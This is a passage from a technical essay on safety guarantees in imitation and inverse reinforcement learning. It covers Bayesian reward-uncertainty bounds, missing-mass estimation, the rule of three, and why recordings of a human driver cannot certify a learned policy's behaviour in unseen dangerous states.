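$$k = \Big\lceil M\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{M\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \Big\rceil$$

and $z_{1-\delta}$ is a quantile of the standard normal distribution, about 1.645 for $\delta = 0.05$. In their grid-world experiments they ran the sampler for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves about 495 samples. At $\alpha = 0.95$ the bound is then the 478th smallest loss, where a plain estimate would be about the 470th. At $\alpha = 0.99$ it is the 494th. At $\alpha = 0.999$ the formula asks for the 496th, which doesn't exist, so covering all but the least likely thousandth of the posterior requires more samples.

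The $\alpha$ in this bound refers only to uncertainty about the reward. The $\delta$ is the chance that the sampled losses put the quantile too low, and more computation can reduce that error without new demonstrations. In Abbeel and Ng's theorem, $\delta$ is instead the chance of an unlucky draw of demonstrations. Like the earlier bounds, this one accounts for chance events on the road only through the averages in each $J$.

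The method takes the features, the softmax model and the environment as given. If the shuttle company's simulator leaves out the drop, every $Z_i$ is computed as if the shuttle never falls, and raising $\alpha$ doesn't help. If no simulated pedestrian steps out, a policy that wouldn't brake for such a pedestrian loses nothing under any sampled reward.

### Results in a grid world and in simulated driving

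Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grid worlds with 81 cells, eight types of terrain and $\gamma = 0.9$. For comparison, they inverted Syed and Schapire's sample-complexity formula, which is based on Hoeffding's inequality, to get a bound for a given number of demonstrations. Both bounds apply to policies produced by Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
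| Inferred-reward bound, $\alpha = 0.95$ | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Hoeffding-type bound | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |

The Hoeffding-type bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94. In these worlds, two policies can differ by at most 10 in expected return, because any two terrain weights differ by at most 1 and the discount factors sum to 10. A bound of 142.59 therefore rules out nothing, while 0.94 is about a tenth of the possible range.

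The inferred-reward bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. But the test favoured the method, because Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the uniform distribution it uses as its prior, and the demonstrators were perfect, which matched the high value of $c$. When the demonstrators took a random action a fifth of the time, bounds computed with $c = 50$ were often too low, while those computed with $1 < c \le 10$ were reliable. With a real driver, someone has to choose $c$ without knowing which value is right.

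Their driving task, on a simulated highway much like Abbeel and Ng's, shows more clearly what inference adds. The reward has six features, one for each of the three lanes and two verges and one for collisions. A single demonstration of 100 steps changed lanes at random while avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Brown and Niekum then computed both kinds of bound for three hand-made policies, averaging over 20 repetitions:

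| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Inferred-reward bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the policy with 13.65 collisions as the best of the three and the policy with none as the worst. This version of the bound is the largest gap between the policy's and the demonstrator's counts for any single feature, which corresponds to a reward that puts all its weight on that feature. A car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, so the largest gaps tend to come from lanes. If the demonstrator spent a third of its time in the right lane, its discounted count there would be about 3.3, while a policy that almost never leaves that lane has a count near 10. The policy with 13.65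 collisions ignores other cars and changes lanes at random, so its lane counts resemble the demonstrator's.

The posterior gives little weight to a reward based only on staying in the right lane, because a demonstrator with that reward would not keep leaving the lane. It gives more weight to rewards that penalise collisions, because these make the demonstrator's choices likely in states where a different choice would have hit a car. The ranking is therefore correct. But the bounds for the safe policy and the careless one are close, at 0.85 and 1.09, and a company could not work out from either number alone how many cars the policy hits.

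### The same idea with images

Finding the best policy for every sampled reward is impractical in most realistic tasks. For an Atari game, it takes more than ten hours of training to produce one sample, according to Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX, needs a set of demonstrations and some judgements about which of two is better. The likelihood of preferring run $\tau_j$ to run $\tau_i$ is

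$$\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a run and $\beta$ expresses confidence in the judgements. This needs no planning. A neural network compresses each screen into 64 learned features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. A laptop can then draw 100,000 sampled rewards in about five minutes. To evaluate a policy, they estimate its feature counts, compute its return under every sampled reward, and take the 5th percentile as a 95% lower bound.

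They gave the method 12 ranked demonstrations of each game and then evaluated several policies, including one that does nothing:

| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 95% lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, weakest partly trained policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
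| Breakout, never releases the ball | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

In Beam Rider, a policy of doing nothing had an excellent mean return but a poor confidence bound. Doing nothing keeps the game going until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps, so even a tiny average reward per step adds up to a high total. But under some plausible reward functions, each step has a slightly negative reward, so the total is very low.

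The bounds were misleading in Breakout. The policy that never releases the ball scored zero but had a higher bound than the weakest partly trained policy, which scored some points. The best policy had by far the lowest bound. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the rankings contained little evidence about the later stages of the game, in which the best policy breaks the upper rows of bricks. This lack of evidence made the method uncertain about a successful policy, and it would cause the same uncertainty about harmful outcomes missing from the demonstrations.

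Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding one run of each misjudged policy to the rankings. The best policy's bound rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. This fix required running both policies, which is harmless in a video game but would be dangerous beside an unguarded drop. Brown and colleagues also note that the bounds are safe only if the learned features are good, the sampling works and the preferences are accurate. If the 64 features omit something important, no sampled reward can penalise it, and they leave detecting missing features to future work.

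### What avoiding a danger reveals

Suppose swerving around a pothole lowers a driver's return by 0.1, and driving through it lowers the return by $h$. With $c = 50$, the softmax model gives swerving a probability of 0.7% if $h = 0$ and 99.3% if $h = 0.2$. Observing one swerve therefore multiplies the odds of $h = 0.2$ against $h = 0$ by about 150.

The same swerve gives almost no evidence about whether the cost is 0.2 or 0.9, since the detour is nearly certain in both cases. Even 100 separate such swerves only double the odds in favour of 0.9. A swerve suggests that the danger costs more than the detour, but not how much more. To show that a danger is very costly, the driver would have to accept a very costly detour to avoid it.

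Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a small grid of white and red cells. A single demonstration shows that white is preferable to red. The most likely reward makes red only slightly worse, and the best policy for that reward crosses red cells. They then improve the policy one state at a time, always choosing the change that most reduces the 0.99 value at risk. The resulting policy avoids red cells, because red could be much worse than the demonstration can establish.

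The shuttle driver's choices give even less evidence about the drop. $Q^*_R$ assumes optimal behaviour after each action, so after steering slightly towards the edge from the middle of the road, the driver would steer back with only a small correction. If the vehicle responds reliably and falling brings no benefit, the penalty for falling affects none of the recorded choices. On an icy road, where the shuttle might slide, the driver's distance from the edge would give evidence about that penalty.

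When no recorded choice depends on a weight, the likelihood is the same for all its values and the posterior equals the prior, assuming that the prior treats this weight as independent of the others. Suppose a learned policy is optimal except that it goes over the drop on 1% of trips, and that a fall costs an unknown $h$ between 0 and 1. The policy's loss is then $0.01h$. Two engineers analyse the same million state-action pairs:

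- One engineer has a uniform prior on $h$. The 95th percentile of $h$ is 0.95, so the bound on the loss is 0.0095.
- The other is 96% sure that the ground beyond the edge is harmless, with $h = 0$, and gives 4% to $h = 1$. The 95th percentile is 0, so the bound on the loss is 0.

The second engineer's bound is zero for a policy that would send about 1,000 of the fleet's 100,000 trips over the edge. More recordings of normal driving would not change either bound. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.97 would raise the second bound from 0 to 0.01. Brown and Niekum also mention the conditional value at risk, which averages the losses in the worst part of the distribution. For the worst 5%, the second engineer's average is 0.008. This measure is less sensitive to the exact cut-off, but it still depends entirely on the prior.

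Forcing the absolute weights to add up to 1 can make matters worse. A large weight on the drop leaves less for the features that do influence the driver's choices, so those choices look more like chance. For example, suppose the model gives the driver's choice between two actions a probability of 0.88 when the drop has no weight. If the drop takes 0.9 of the total weight, the difference between the actions shrinks to a tenth and the probability falls to 0.55. Ten such choices are then about 110 times more probable under a weight of zero than under a weight of 0.9, even though none of them involved the drop.

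### When nobody recorded the alternatives

Brown and Niekum's likelihood compares the demonstrator's action with actions the demonstrator did not take, so it requires a model of where those other actions lead. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) examine what we can learn from recordings without such a model. They look for the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. To check whether a reward belongs to this set, we must know what the expert would have gained by acting differently. If an action never appears in the recordings, its consequences stay unknown no matter how many recordings we have. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the feasible set from recordings that cover only part of the possible states and actions.

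The data can determine two sets, one contained in the true feasible set and one containing it. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in every environment consistent with the recordings. The super-feasible set contains those that do so in at least one such environment. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter pair is learnable.

Suppose the shuttle's driver always drives past a gap in a hedge, and no recording shows a vehicle going through it. The gap might lead to a shortcut or to the drop.

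- A reward of −1 for any action the driver did not take, and 0 otherwise, makes the driver optimal wherever the gap leads. It belongs to both sets.
- A reward of 0.5 for arriving by road, 1 for arriving by a short cut and −1 for falling makes the driver optimal only if the gap leads to the drop. It belongs to the super-feasible set alone.
- A reward of 10 for entering the gap, and 0 for everything else, would have sent the driver through it in any environment. It belongs to neither set.

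So the recordings can't establish that the driver dislikes falling. The sensible reward is merely one that they fail to exclude.

When the only data are recordings of the expert, every reward in the sub-feasible set also gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action, in every state the expert visits. Suppose the recordings include the driver braking for a pedestrian. Braking is uncomfortable, but the driver accepts that to avoid a much worse outcome. A reward that describes this motive gives braking a lower immediate value than driving on, so it can't be in the sub-feasible set. The recordings don't show what would have happened without braking, so they can't justify such a reward. Lazzati and colleagues observe that this restriction brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behaviour cloning. It disappears for an action whose consequences are known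 and differ from those of the expert's action. In this example, basic physics would be enough to predict the consequences of not braking.

Their algorithm PIRLO also allows for sampling error by sorting candidate rewards into three groups: those compatible with the expert with high probability, those incompatible with high probability, and those that can't be classified from the data. In the later *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) replace the yes-or-no question of whether a reward is compatible with a measure of how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under that reward. This makes the problem manageable in some large environments where learning the feasible set is not. But the best possible return also depends on unrecorded actions, so with offline data they again need versions of the measure that allow for every environment consistent with the recordings.

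### Acting on what remains unknown

When several rewards are compatible with the demonstrations, one can plan for the worst of them. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the option that minimises the largest possible loss over all compatible rewards, without using a prior. In the example of the two engineers, this gives a worst-case loss of 0.01, regardless of what either engineer believes about the drop.

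The resulting bounds can be wide. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulation of a three-lane road, the task is to predict how strongly a person prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true value is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the rewards compatible with the data give values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the person could prefer either policy. Their method's estimate is 0.20, the middle of the range, which could be off by up to 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary compatible reward could give an error of up to 1.64.

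Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, address the same problem when an engineer writes the reward by hand. Their engineer has thought about grass, dirt and a target, and the robot later encounters lava. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants in the training environment. If $\tilde\phi$ contains the feature counts that the written reward produces there, one version of their posterior is

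$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $\beta$ reflects trust in the engineer and $Z(w)$ accounts for every other way of behaving in the training environment. This amounts to inverse reinforcement learning from $\beta$ imaginary demonstrations. With a separate feature for lava and no lava in training, the lava weight affects neither $\tilde\phi$ nor $Z(w)$. It keeps its prior distribution, just as the drop's weight does.

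This uncertainty then makes the robot cautious. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) summarises the options. The robot can sample several sets of weights, then maximise the worst reward among them for each state or each trajectory, or compare each state with some baseline features. Since the lava weight varies widely between samples, the robot goes round the lava. In the experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it did so even when the engineer had built no lava detector and the robot had to work from raw sensor readings.

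This caution also depends on the prior. If the robot samples 20 values from the second engineer's prior, there is a 44% chance that none of them makes the drop harmful, in which case the robot has no reason to avoid the drop.

Recording more kinds of behaviour reduces uncertainty about the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far its return falls short of the best possible, and keeps only the rewards consistent with all the limits. In a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew just one, the true optimal policy's shortfall under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

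However, a new demonstrator who visits new state-action pairs doesn't always help. The theorem guarantees progress if the newcomer's declared shortfall is below a limit, which is the share of its time spent on new pairs divided by the number of pairs already visited. If 1,000 pairs have already been visited and the newcomer spends 5% of its time on new ones, the limit is 0.00005.

For state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited, Kim and colleagues propose a penalty. They keep only rewards under which taking any unvisited pair loses at least a margin $m$ compared with acting optimally. If a policy spends a share $x$ of its discounted time on such pairs, its return under any of these rewards is below the best possible by at least

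$$m\,x - \varepsilon_{\min},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest shortfall declared for any demonstrator. With $m = 0.1$, $x = 0.02$ and one perfect demonstrator, the gap is at least 0.002. With $\varepsilon_{\min} = 0.1$, the value declared in their grid-world experiment, the expression is negative and guarantees nothing.

The designer chooses this penalty, and the data contain no evidence that the unvisited pairs are bad. The penalty correctly discourages approaching the drop, because every way of reaching the edge involves unvisited pairs and staying on the road does not. But it does not favour braking for a pedestrian who appears in none of the recordings, because braking and driving on are then both unvisited and the same minimum penalty applies to both.

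## States absent from the data: their probability can be bounded, their harm cannot

Suppose none of the shuttle company's 1,000 recorded trips includes a pedestrian stepping out. The trips still provide evidence about how often this happens, because a frequent event would probably have appeared in them. But counting trips cannot show how much harm results when a shuttle fails to brake. A guarantee that covers unseen states needs numbers for both the probability and the harm, so the number for harm has to come from another source.

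### Estimating the missing mass

The missing mass of a data set is the total probability, under the demonstrator, of everything that does not appear in it. States within one trip are strongly correlated, so it is simplest to count whole trips. Suppose the company sorts its trips into kinds by their most unusual event, such as "nothing unusual", "cyclist overtakes" or "dog in the road". If kind $x$ has probability $p(x)$, the missing mass is

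$$M = \sum_{x \text{ not in the data}} p(x).$$

The company cannot compute this sum, since it knows neither the probabilities nor which kinds are missing.

The usual way to estimate it comes from wartime codebreaking. As McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, recount, the German navy's Enigma machine used a three-letter sequence as part of its key. Operators chose the sequence from a book and tended to pick entries that others had already used, for example at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Alan Turing wanted to estimate how likely it was that the current sequence had come up before. I. J. Good, who worked with Turing, published the analysis in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the share of the sample made up of kinds that occur exactly once:

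$$G = \frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{N}.$$

To see why this works, remove one trip from the data and check whether its kind occurs among the other $N-1$. It is new to them exactly when its kind occurs once in the full data set. So $G$ is the share of trips that would have been a surprise to someone who had seen all the others. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_x p(x)\,(1-p(x))^{N-1},$$

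which is the expected missing mass after $N-1$ trips. This differs from the expected missing mass after $N$ trips by at most $1/N$.

Suppose four kinds of trip occur exactly once in the company's 1,000 recordings: one with a dog in the road, one with a fallen branch, one with an ambulance and one with a runaway bin. Then $G = 0.004$, and about 400 of the fleet's 100,000 trips should be of kinds missing from the recordings.

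The company may care only about kinds that call for evasive action. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes a version of the estimate that counts only "interesting" items. The driver only waited for the ambulance, so it is left out, and the estimate becomes 0.003.

### How far off the estimate can be

McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

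$$M \le G + (2\sqrt2+\sqrt3)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{N}},$$

whatever the distribution. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is 0.29. The company can therefore be confident only that the missing mass is below about 0.30, although its estimate is 0.004. Reducing the second term to 0.0001, the probability of the pedestrian, would take about 8.5 billion trips.

Typical errors are smaller than this. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that the worst-case mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is between $0.608/N$ and $0.617/N$. For 1,000 trips, that is a typical error of about 0.025. No estimator has a worst-case mean squared error below $0.25/N$, which for 1,000 trips is a typical error of about 0.016, or 160 times the pedestrian's probability.

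Such worst-case bounds can be far too large for a particular distribution. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) describes a case in which the missing mass is typically about $1/N$, while the best previous bound is too large by a factor of the square root of the number of kinds.

When there is a single rare hazard, the estimate of the missing mass is almost exactly right on average but wrong in nearly every data set. Suppose the only kinds of trip are "nothing unusual" and "pedestrian steps out". In 90.5% of data sets the pedestrian is absent, so the estimate is 0 and the true missing mass is 0.0001. In another 9% the pedestrian appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0.001 and the true missing mass is 0.

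*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no estimator of the missing mass can achieve a small relative error for every distribution, even as the sample grows without limit. The paper also gives a simpler example for a fixed sample size $N$, using two distributions that almost always produce a single common outcome. With $N = 1{,}000$, all other outcomes together have a probability of one in a million under one distribution and one in 100 million under the other. In either case, 1,000 trips will almost certainly contain only the common outcome, so any estimator gives the same answer even though the two missing masses differ by a factor of 100.

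The Good-Turing estimate does have a small relative error when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning there are many kinds of events and their probabilities fall off slowly. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern. A city's traffic might too, but a fixed route with one or two rare dangers probably doesn't.

The result also depends on how the company defines a kind of trip. If it compares raw sensor readings, no two trips are identical, so every trip counts as a kind seen once and $G = 1$, which is accurate but useless. If the kinds are too broad, "pedestrian near the van" might include both people who stay on the pavement and people who step out. The estimate would then count stepping out as already seen, even if no recorded trip includes it.

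### The rule of three

There is a simpler and much tighter limit for an event that someone names in advance. If the event has probability $p$ on each trip, and trips are independent, the chance that $N$ trips all lack it is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the largest $p$ that the clean record leaves plausible:

$$p = 1-\delta^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ the logarithm is 2.996, so the 95% upper limit is about $3/N$, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above about 3% at 95% confidence.

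For the company's 1,000 trips, the limit is 0.003, 30 times the true probability of encountering the pedestrian. To certify a rate of at most one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trips without an encounter. That is unlikely, because the true rate is one in 10,000, so 30,000 trips would contain three encounters on average.

The rule bounds the probability of one named event, but many unseen events can have a much higher total probability. Suppose the route has 100 different hazards, each with probability 0.001 per trip. Each is absent from 1,000 trips with probability 0.37, so about 37 of them will be missing, with a total probability of about 0.037, or 12 times the limit of 0.003. The Good-Turing estimate is accurate here, because about 37 other hazards will occur exactly once, so $G$ will also be about 0.037.

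A second batch of recordings gives the company a much better guarantee on the total probability of the unseen kinds of trip, called the missing mass. After the first 1,000 trips, the list of unseen kinds is fixed, though unknown, so "a trip of a kind not in the first batch" counts as an event named in advance. If none of 1,000 further trips is of a new kind, the 95% limit on the first batch's missing mass is 0.003. If four of them are, the limit is about 0.009. Both are far below the 0.30 from McAllester and Schapire's theorem.

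Some statisticians object to upper limits of this kind. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that limits meant to be conservative can backfire when used in later decisions. Suppose the company compares a private road, with no encounters in 100 trips, with a high street that had 20 encounters in 10,000. The upper limits are about 0.03 and 0.003, so a company that compares limits would choose the high street. The paper recommends putting existing knowledge about the event into a prior distribution and using the whole posterior. Priors meant to express no knowledge can disagree. After 1,000 clean trips, a uniform prior gives an average rate of about 0.001, and another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives half that. An informative prior avoids an arbitrary choice between these, but its result depends on the quality of the knowledge used to build it.

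### How many miles without a death

In a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the same formula to work out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers cause or suffer 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as an independent trial, the required distance without a death, at 95% confidence, is

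$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to travel 8.8 billion miles. That would take about 400 years and involve around 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher.

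Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo reports that its robotaxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. If no one had died in a crash involving them, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's report. But Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance on comparable streets. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but much weaker evidence about deaths alone.

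The automated system was driving during these test miles, so a crash-free mile is evidence about both how often it meets a danger and how it responds. The shuttle company's recordings are of a human driver, so they can bound only how often the danger arises. Even if they contained 30,000 clean trips, the learned policy might still hit the first pedestrian it met.

### Conditions for a limit on unseen events

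The calculation requires independent trips. Suppose the company records its 1,000 trips over 20 days, and pedestrians step out mainly when there is a football match nearby. If none of the 20 was a match day, the relevant sample size is 20, and the company can conclude only that at most about 14% of days are match days. It may believe it has shown that encounters occur on fewer than 0.3% of trips, but they could be routine on match days.

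The bound also holds only if conditions stay the same as when the data was recorded. Recordings from the summer holidays can't bound how often children will be on the road in term time. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, and Quartz (2026) reports that its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Its 271.3 million miles therefore can't bound how often its cars would crash in a blizzard. Waymo also assesses each software release separately. Miles driven under an old release are evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two drive alike.

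Deleting the trips with hard braking, as in the earlier example, also invalidates the limit. From a million remaining trips, the company would calculate a limit of 0.000003, when the true rate is 0.0001.

The missing mass is a probability under the demonstrator. The demonstrator never reaches the drop, so the drop adds nothing to the missing mass, whatever the size of the data set. A learner that drifts towards the edge can still reach the drop on every trip.

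In one case, the driver's missing mass does limit where the learner goes. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, study a problem with a finite number of states and a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. Their learner copies that action wherever the recordings contain it, so it behaves just as the driver would until it meets an unrecorded state. Its chance of ever meeting one is therefore the same as the driver's. If 0.3% of the driver's trips would include an unrecorded state, so would 0.3% of the learner's. On the other 99.7%, the learner does exactly what the driver would do and stays well away from the drop.

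Rajaraman and colleagues show that, at any given step, the expected probability of unrecorded states is at most of order $|S|/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $N$ is the number of recorded trips. With 100,000 distinguishable positions and 1,000 trips, this ratio is 100, so the bound gives no information about a probability, which can't exceed 1. A neural network also makes small errors in recorded states, and those errors can take it to states the driver would never visit.

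### Two worlds with the same recordings

A small missing mass, the total probability of the states absent from the data, does not limit how badly a policy behaves in those states. If the missing mass is 0.004, a policy that is wrong in all of those states and right everywhere else has an overall error rate of only 0.4%. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues show that a classifier's error on cases outside the training set can, with high probability, differ greatly from its measured error, even when the sample is large.

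Imagine two worlds in which the shuttle company makes its recordings. In both, a pedestrian sometimes steps out from behind the van, and the human driver always brakes. In the harmless world, pedestrians who step out always jump back in time, so a shuttle that carried on would hit nobody. In the fatal world they don't jump back. The argument that recordings alone cannot rule out the fatal world has four premises:

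1. The two worlds are identical except for what happens if a vehicle carries on when a pedestrian steps out.
2. The recordings contain no such encounter.
3. The learning algorithm and the certificate, meaning the number $\varepsilon$ that the company reports as its guarantee, depend only on the recordings and on assumptions that are true in both worlds.
4. The company claims that the certificate is valid in both worlds.

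The probability of a recorded trip depends only on what the driver and the world do in the states on that trip. The two worlds differ only in a state that no recorded trip contains, so any data set without an encounter is equally probable in both and leads to the same learned policy and certificate. If that policy keeps driving when a pedestrian steps out, it hits nobody in one world and kills people in the other. A certificate that is valid in both worlds must therefore be at least as large as the harm in the second.

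Changing the learning algorithm does not avoid the problem. Rajaraman and colleagues note that all policies which copy the driver in the recorded states are equally likely given the data, because the probability of a trip doesn't depend on what the driver would have done in states the trip never reached. The data therefore give no reason to prefer a policy that brakes to one that carries on. If the algorithm produces a policy that brakes, there is another pair of worlds in which braking is the fatal choice, perhaps because a lorry is following too closely. A similar choice between two untried actions, known as the "Heaven or Hell" problem, motivates research on learners that ask for help.

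Mossel and Ohannessian prove their theorem on the missing mass in a similar way, using two distributions that can produce exactly the same sample, so the sample does not determine how probable the unseen outcomes are. In the shuttle example, even if we knew that probability exactly, we still would not know whether the pedestrian jumps back.

### How small a certificate can be

The argument also gives a minimum size for the certificate. Let $p$ be the probability of an encounter on each trip and $L$ the loss of return when the shuttle carries on in the fatal world. For simplicity, suppose that all trips without an encounter look the same, so only one data set without encounters is possible. The policy learned from it carries on when a pedestrian steps out, and the company reports a certificate $\varepsilon$.

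In the fatal world, the policy's expected return is $pL$ below the driver's. If $\varepsilon$ is less than $pL$, the certificate is wrong whenever the recordings contain no encounter, which has probability $(1-p)^N$. The company promises that its certificate fails with probability at most $\delta$, so it cannot allow this if $(1-p)^N$ is greater than $\delta$. It doesn't know $p$, so the promise has to hold for every value of $p$, including the largest one for which a clean record has a probability above $\delta$. That is the value from the rule of three, and therefore

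$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \big(1-\delta^{1/N}\big)\,L \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}\,L.$$

With 1,000 trips, $\delta = 0.05$ and the shuttle's scoring, where a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, the minimum is 0.003. The company cannot use its recordings alone to guarantee fewer than about 300 catastrophes in the fleet's 100,000 trips, even though the expected number of encounters is only ten. A stricter $\delta$ of 0.001 raises the minimum to 0.0069. Recording 30,000 trips without an encounter would lower it to 0.0001 at $\delta = 0.05$. A learner that tossed a coin to choose between braking and carrying on would halve the minimum, because it would be wrong only half the time in either world.

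The recordings affect only the first factor, $\ln(1/\delta)/N$. Suppose the harm is a collision that injures one person, which the company scores as a loss of 1. If the shuttle could instead swerve into a crowd and injure 40 people, $L$ would be 40 and the minimum certificate would be 0.12. A thousand uneventful trips would look the same in either case. Someone has to supply the largest possible loss, and if nobody can, no finite certificate is valid in every world.

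The drop needs a different calculation because the driver's probability of reaching it is zero. Beyond the edge there could be a gentle grass bank or a fatal fall. In either case, the probability that $N$ trips by this driver all miss the edge is 1 for every $N$, so the recordings have exactly the same distribution. No number of further trips by this driver would reveal which case the company faces.

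If the learned policy goes over the edge with probability $d$ per trip, its expected loss there is 0 in the world with the bank and $dL$ in the world with the drop. The certificate must therefore be at least $dL$. For a policy that goes over once in 1,000 trips, this is $0.001L$, however large the data set is. More demonstrations may still lower $d$ by making the learner less likely to drift, but they provide no evidence that the ground beyond the edge is safe.

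### Objections to the two-worlds argument

The driver's behaviour is itself evidence of danger if drivers would behave differently beside a drop than beside a grass bank. People tend to keep away from drops, so careful driving along the edge should make a drop more likely. Suppose a driver beside a harmless bank would cut across the grass once in 1,000 trips, while a driver beside a drop never would. Then 1,000 trips without leaving the road multiply the odds in favour of the drop by 2.7, and 10,000 such trips multiply them by about 22,000. Slowing down beside the parked van on every trip is similar evidence about pedestrians, even if none ever appears.

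This objection rejects the premise that the worlds differ only in the consequences of an untried action, because it assumes the driver's policy differs too. It therefore needs an assumption about why the driver behaves as recorded. A driver who stays off the grass because the company forbids driving on it would produce the same recordings beside a bank and beside a drop. Even if the driver does fear the edge, avoiding it sets no upper limit on the harm from a fall, just as swerving round a pothole set none on the harm from hitting it. Avoidance can justify caution, but it doesn't provide a value for $L$.

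A second way out is to know how the world works. With that knowledge, a learner can predict that a bus will crash if it drives off a cliff, even if no demonstration shows it. Rajaraman and colleagues show that a learner that knows all the transition probabilities can do better in unrecorded states and correct some of its own mistakes, although a loss of order $1/N$ remains on the hardest problems. The certificate then relies on the model to exclude the fatal world, so it is only as reliable as the model is in dangerous states.

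One can also assume that similar states have similar outcomes. If the recordings show the driver braking for people at a zebra crossing, a policy that brakes for them may well brake for someone who steps out from behind a van. But catastrophes often happen where this assumption is weakest. Two positions ten centimetres apart, on either side of the edge, have almost the same coordinates but very different outcomes. A smoothness assumption that doesn't allow for that jump wrongly excludes the fatal world.

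The strongest reply to the claim that bounds "say nothing" about unseen states is that a loose bound is still a bound. Return to the learner that copies the driver exactly in every recorded state. Its return can differ from the driver's only on trips that include an unrecorded state. If such trips have probability at most $m$, and no trip can lose more than $L$, then

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le mL.$$

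This bound is valid in both the harmless world and the fatal one, because it assumes the worst in every unrecorded state. In the simple example where the pedestrian is the only unusual event, the company can use the rule of three for $m$, which gives $\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}L$, equal to the minimum. The company can therefore certify from 1,000 clean trips that such a policy causes at most about 300 catastrophes in 100,000 trips, provided the conditions on the recordings hold. That would be a poor safety record, but the bound rules out a policy that crashes on 1% of its trips.

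Without further assumptions, we can use recordings to bound how often the driver encounters something new, but not to show that a particular response to it is safe. A valid certificate must therefore assume the full loss $L$ for every encounter with an unrecorded state, and $L$ must come from a source other than the recordings. For a hazard like the drop, the certificate also needs a bound on how often the learner leaves the driver's path, which depends on how the learner's small mistakes accumulate during a trip.

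## Covariate shift and compounding errors

A cloning algorithm trains on states the driver reached, but the learned policy has to act in states that its own earlier actions lead to. This difference, called covariate shift, is why a policy can look almost perfect on recorded trips and still drive badly.

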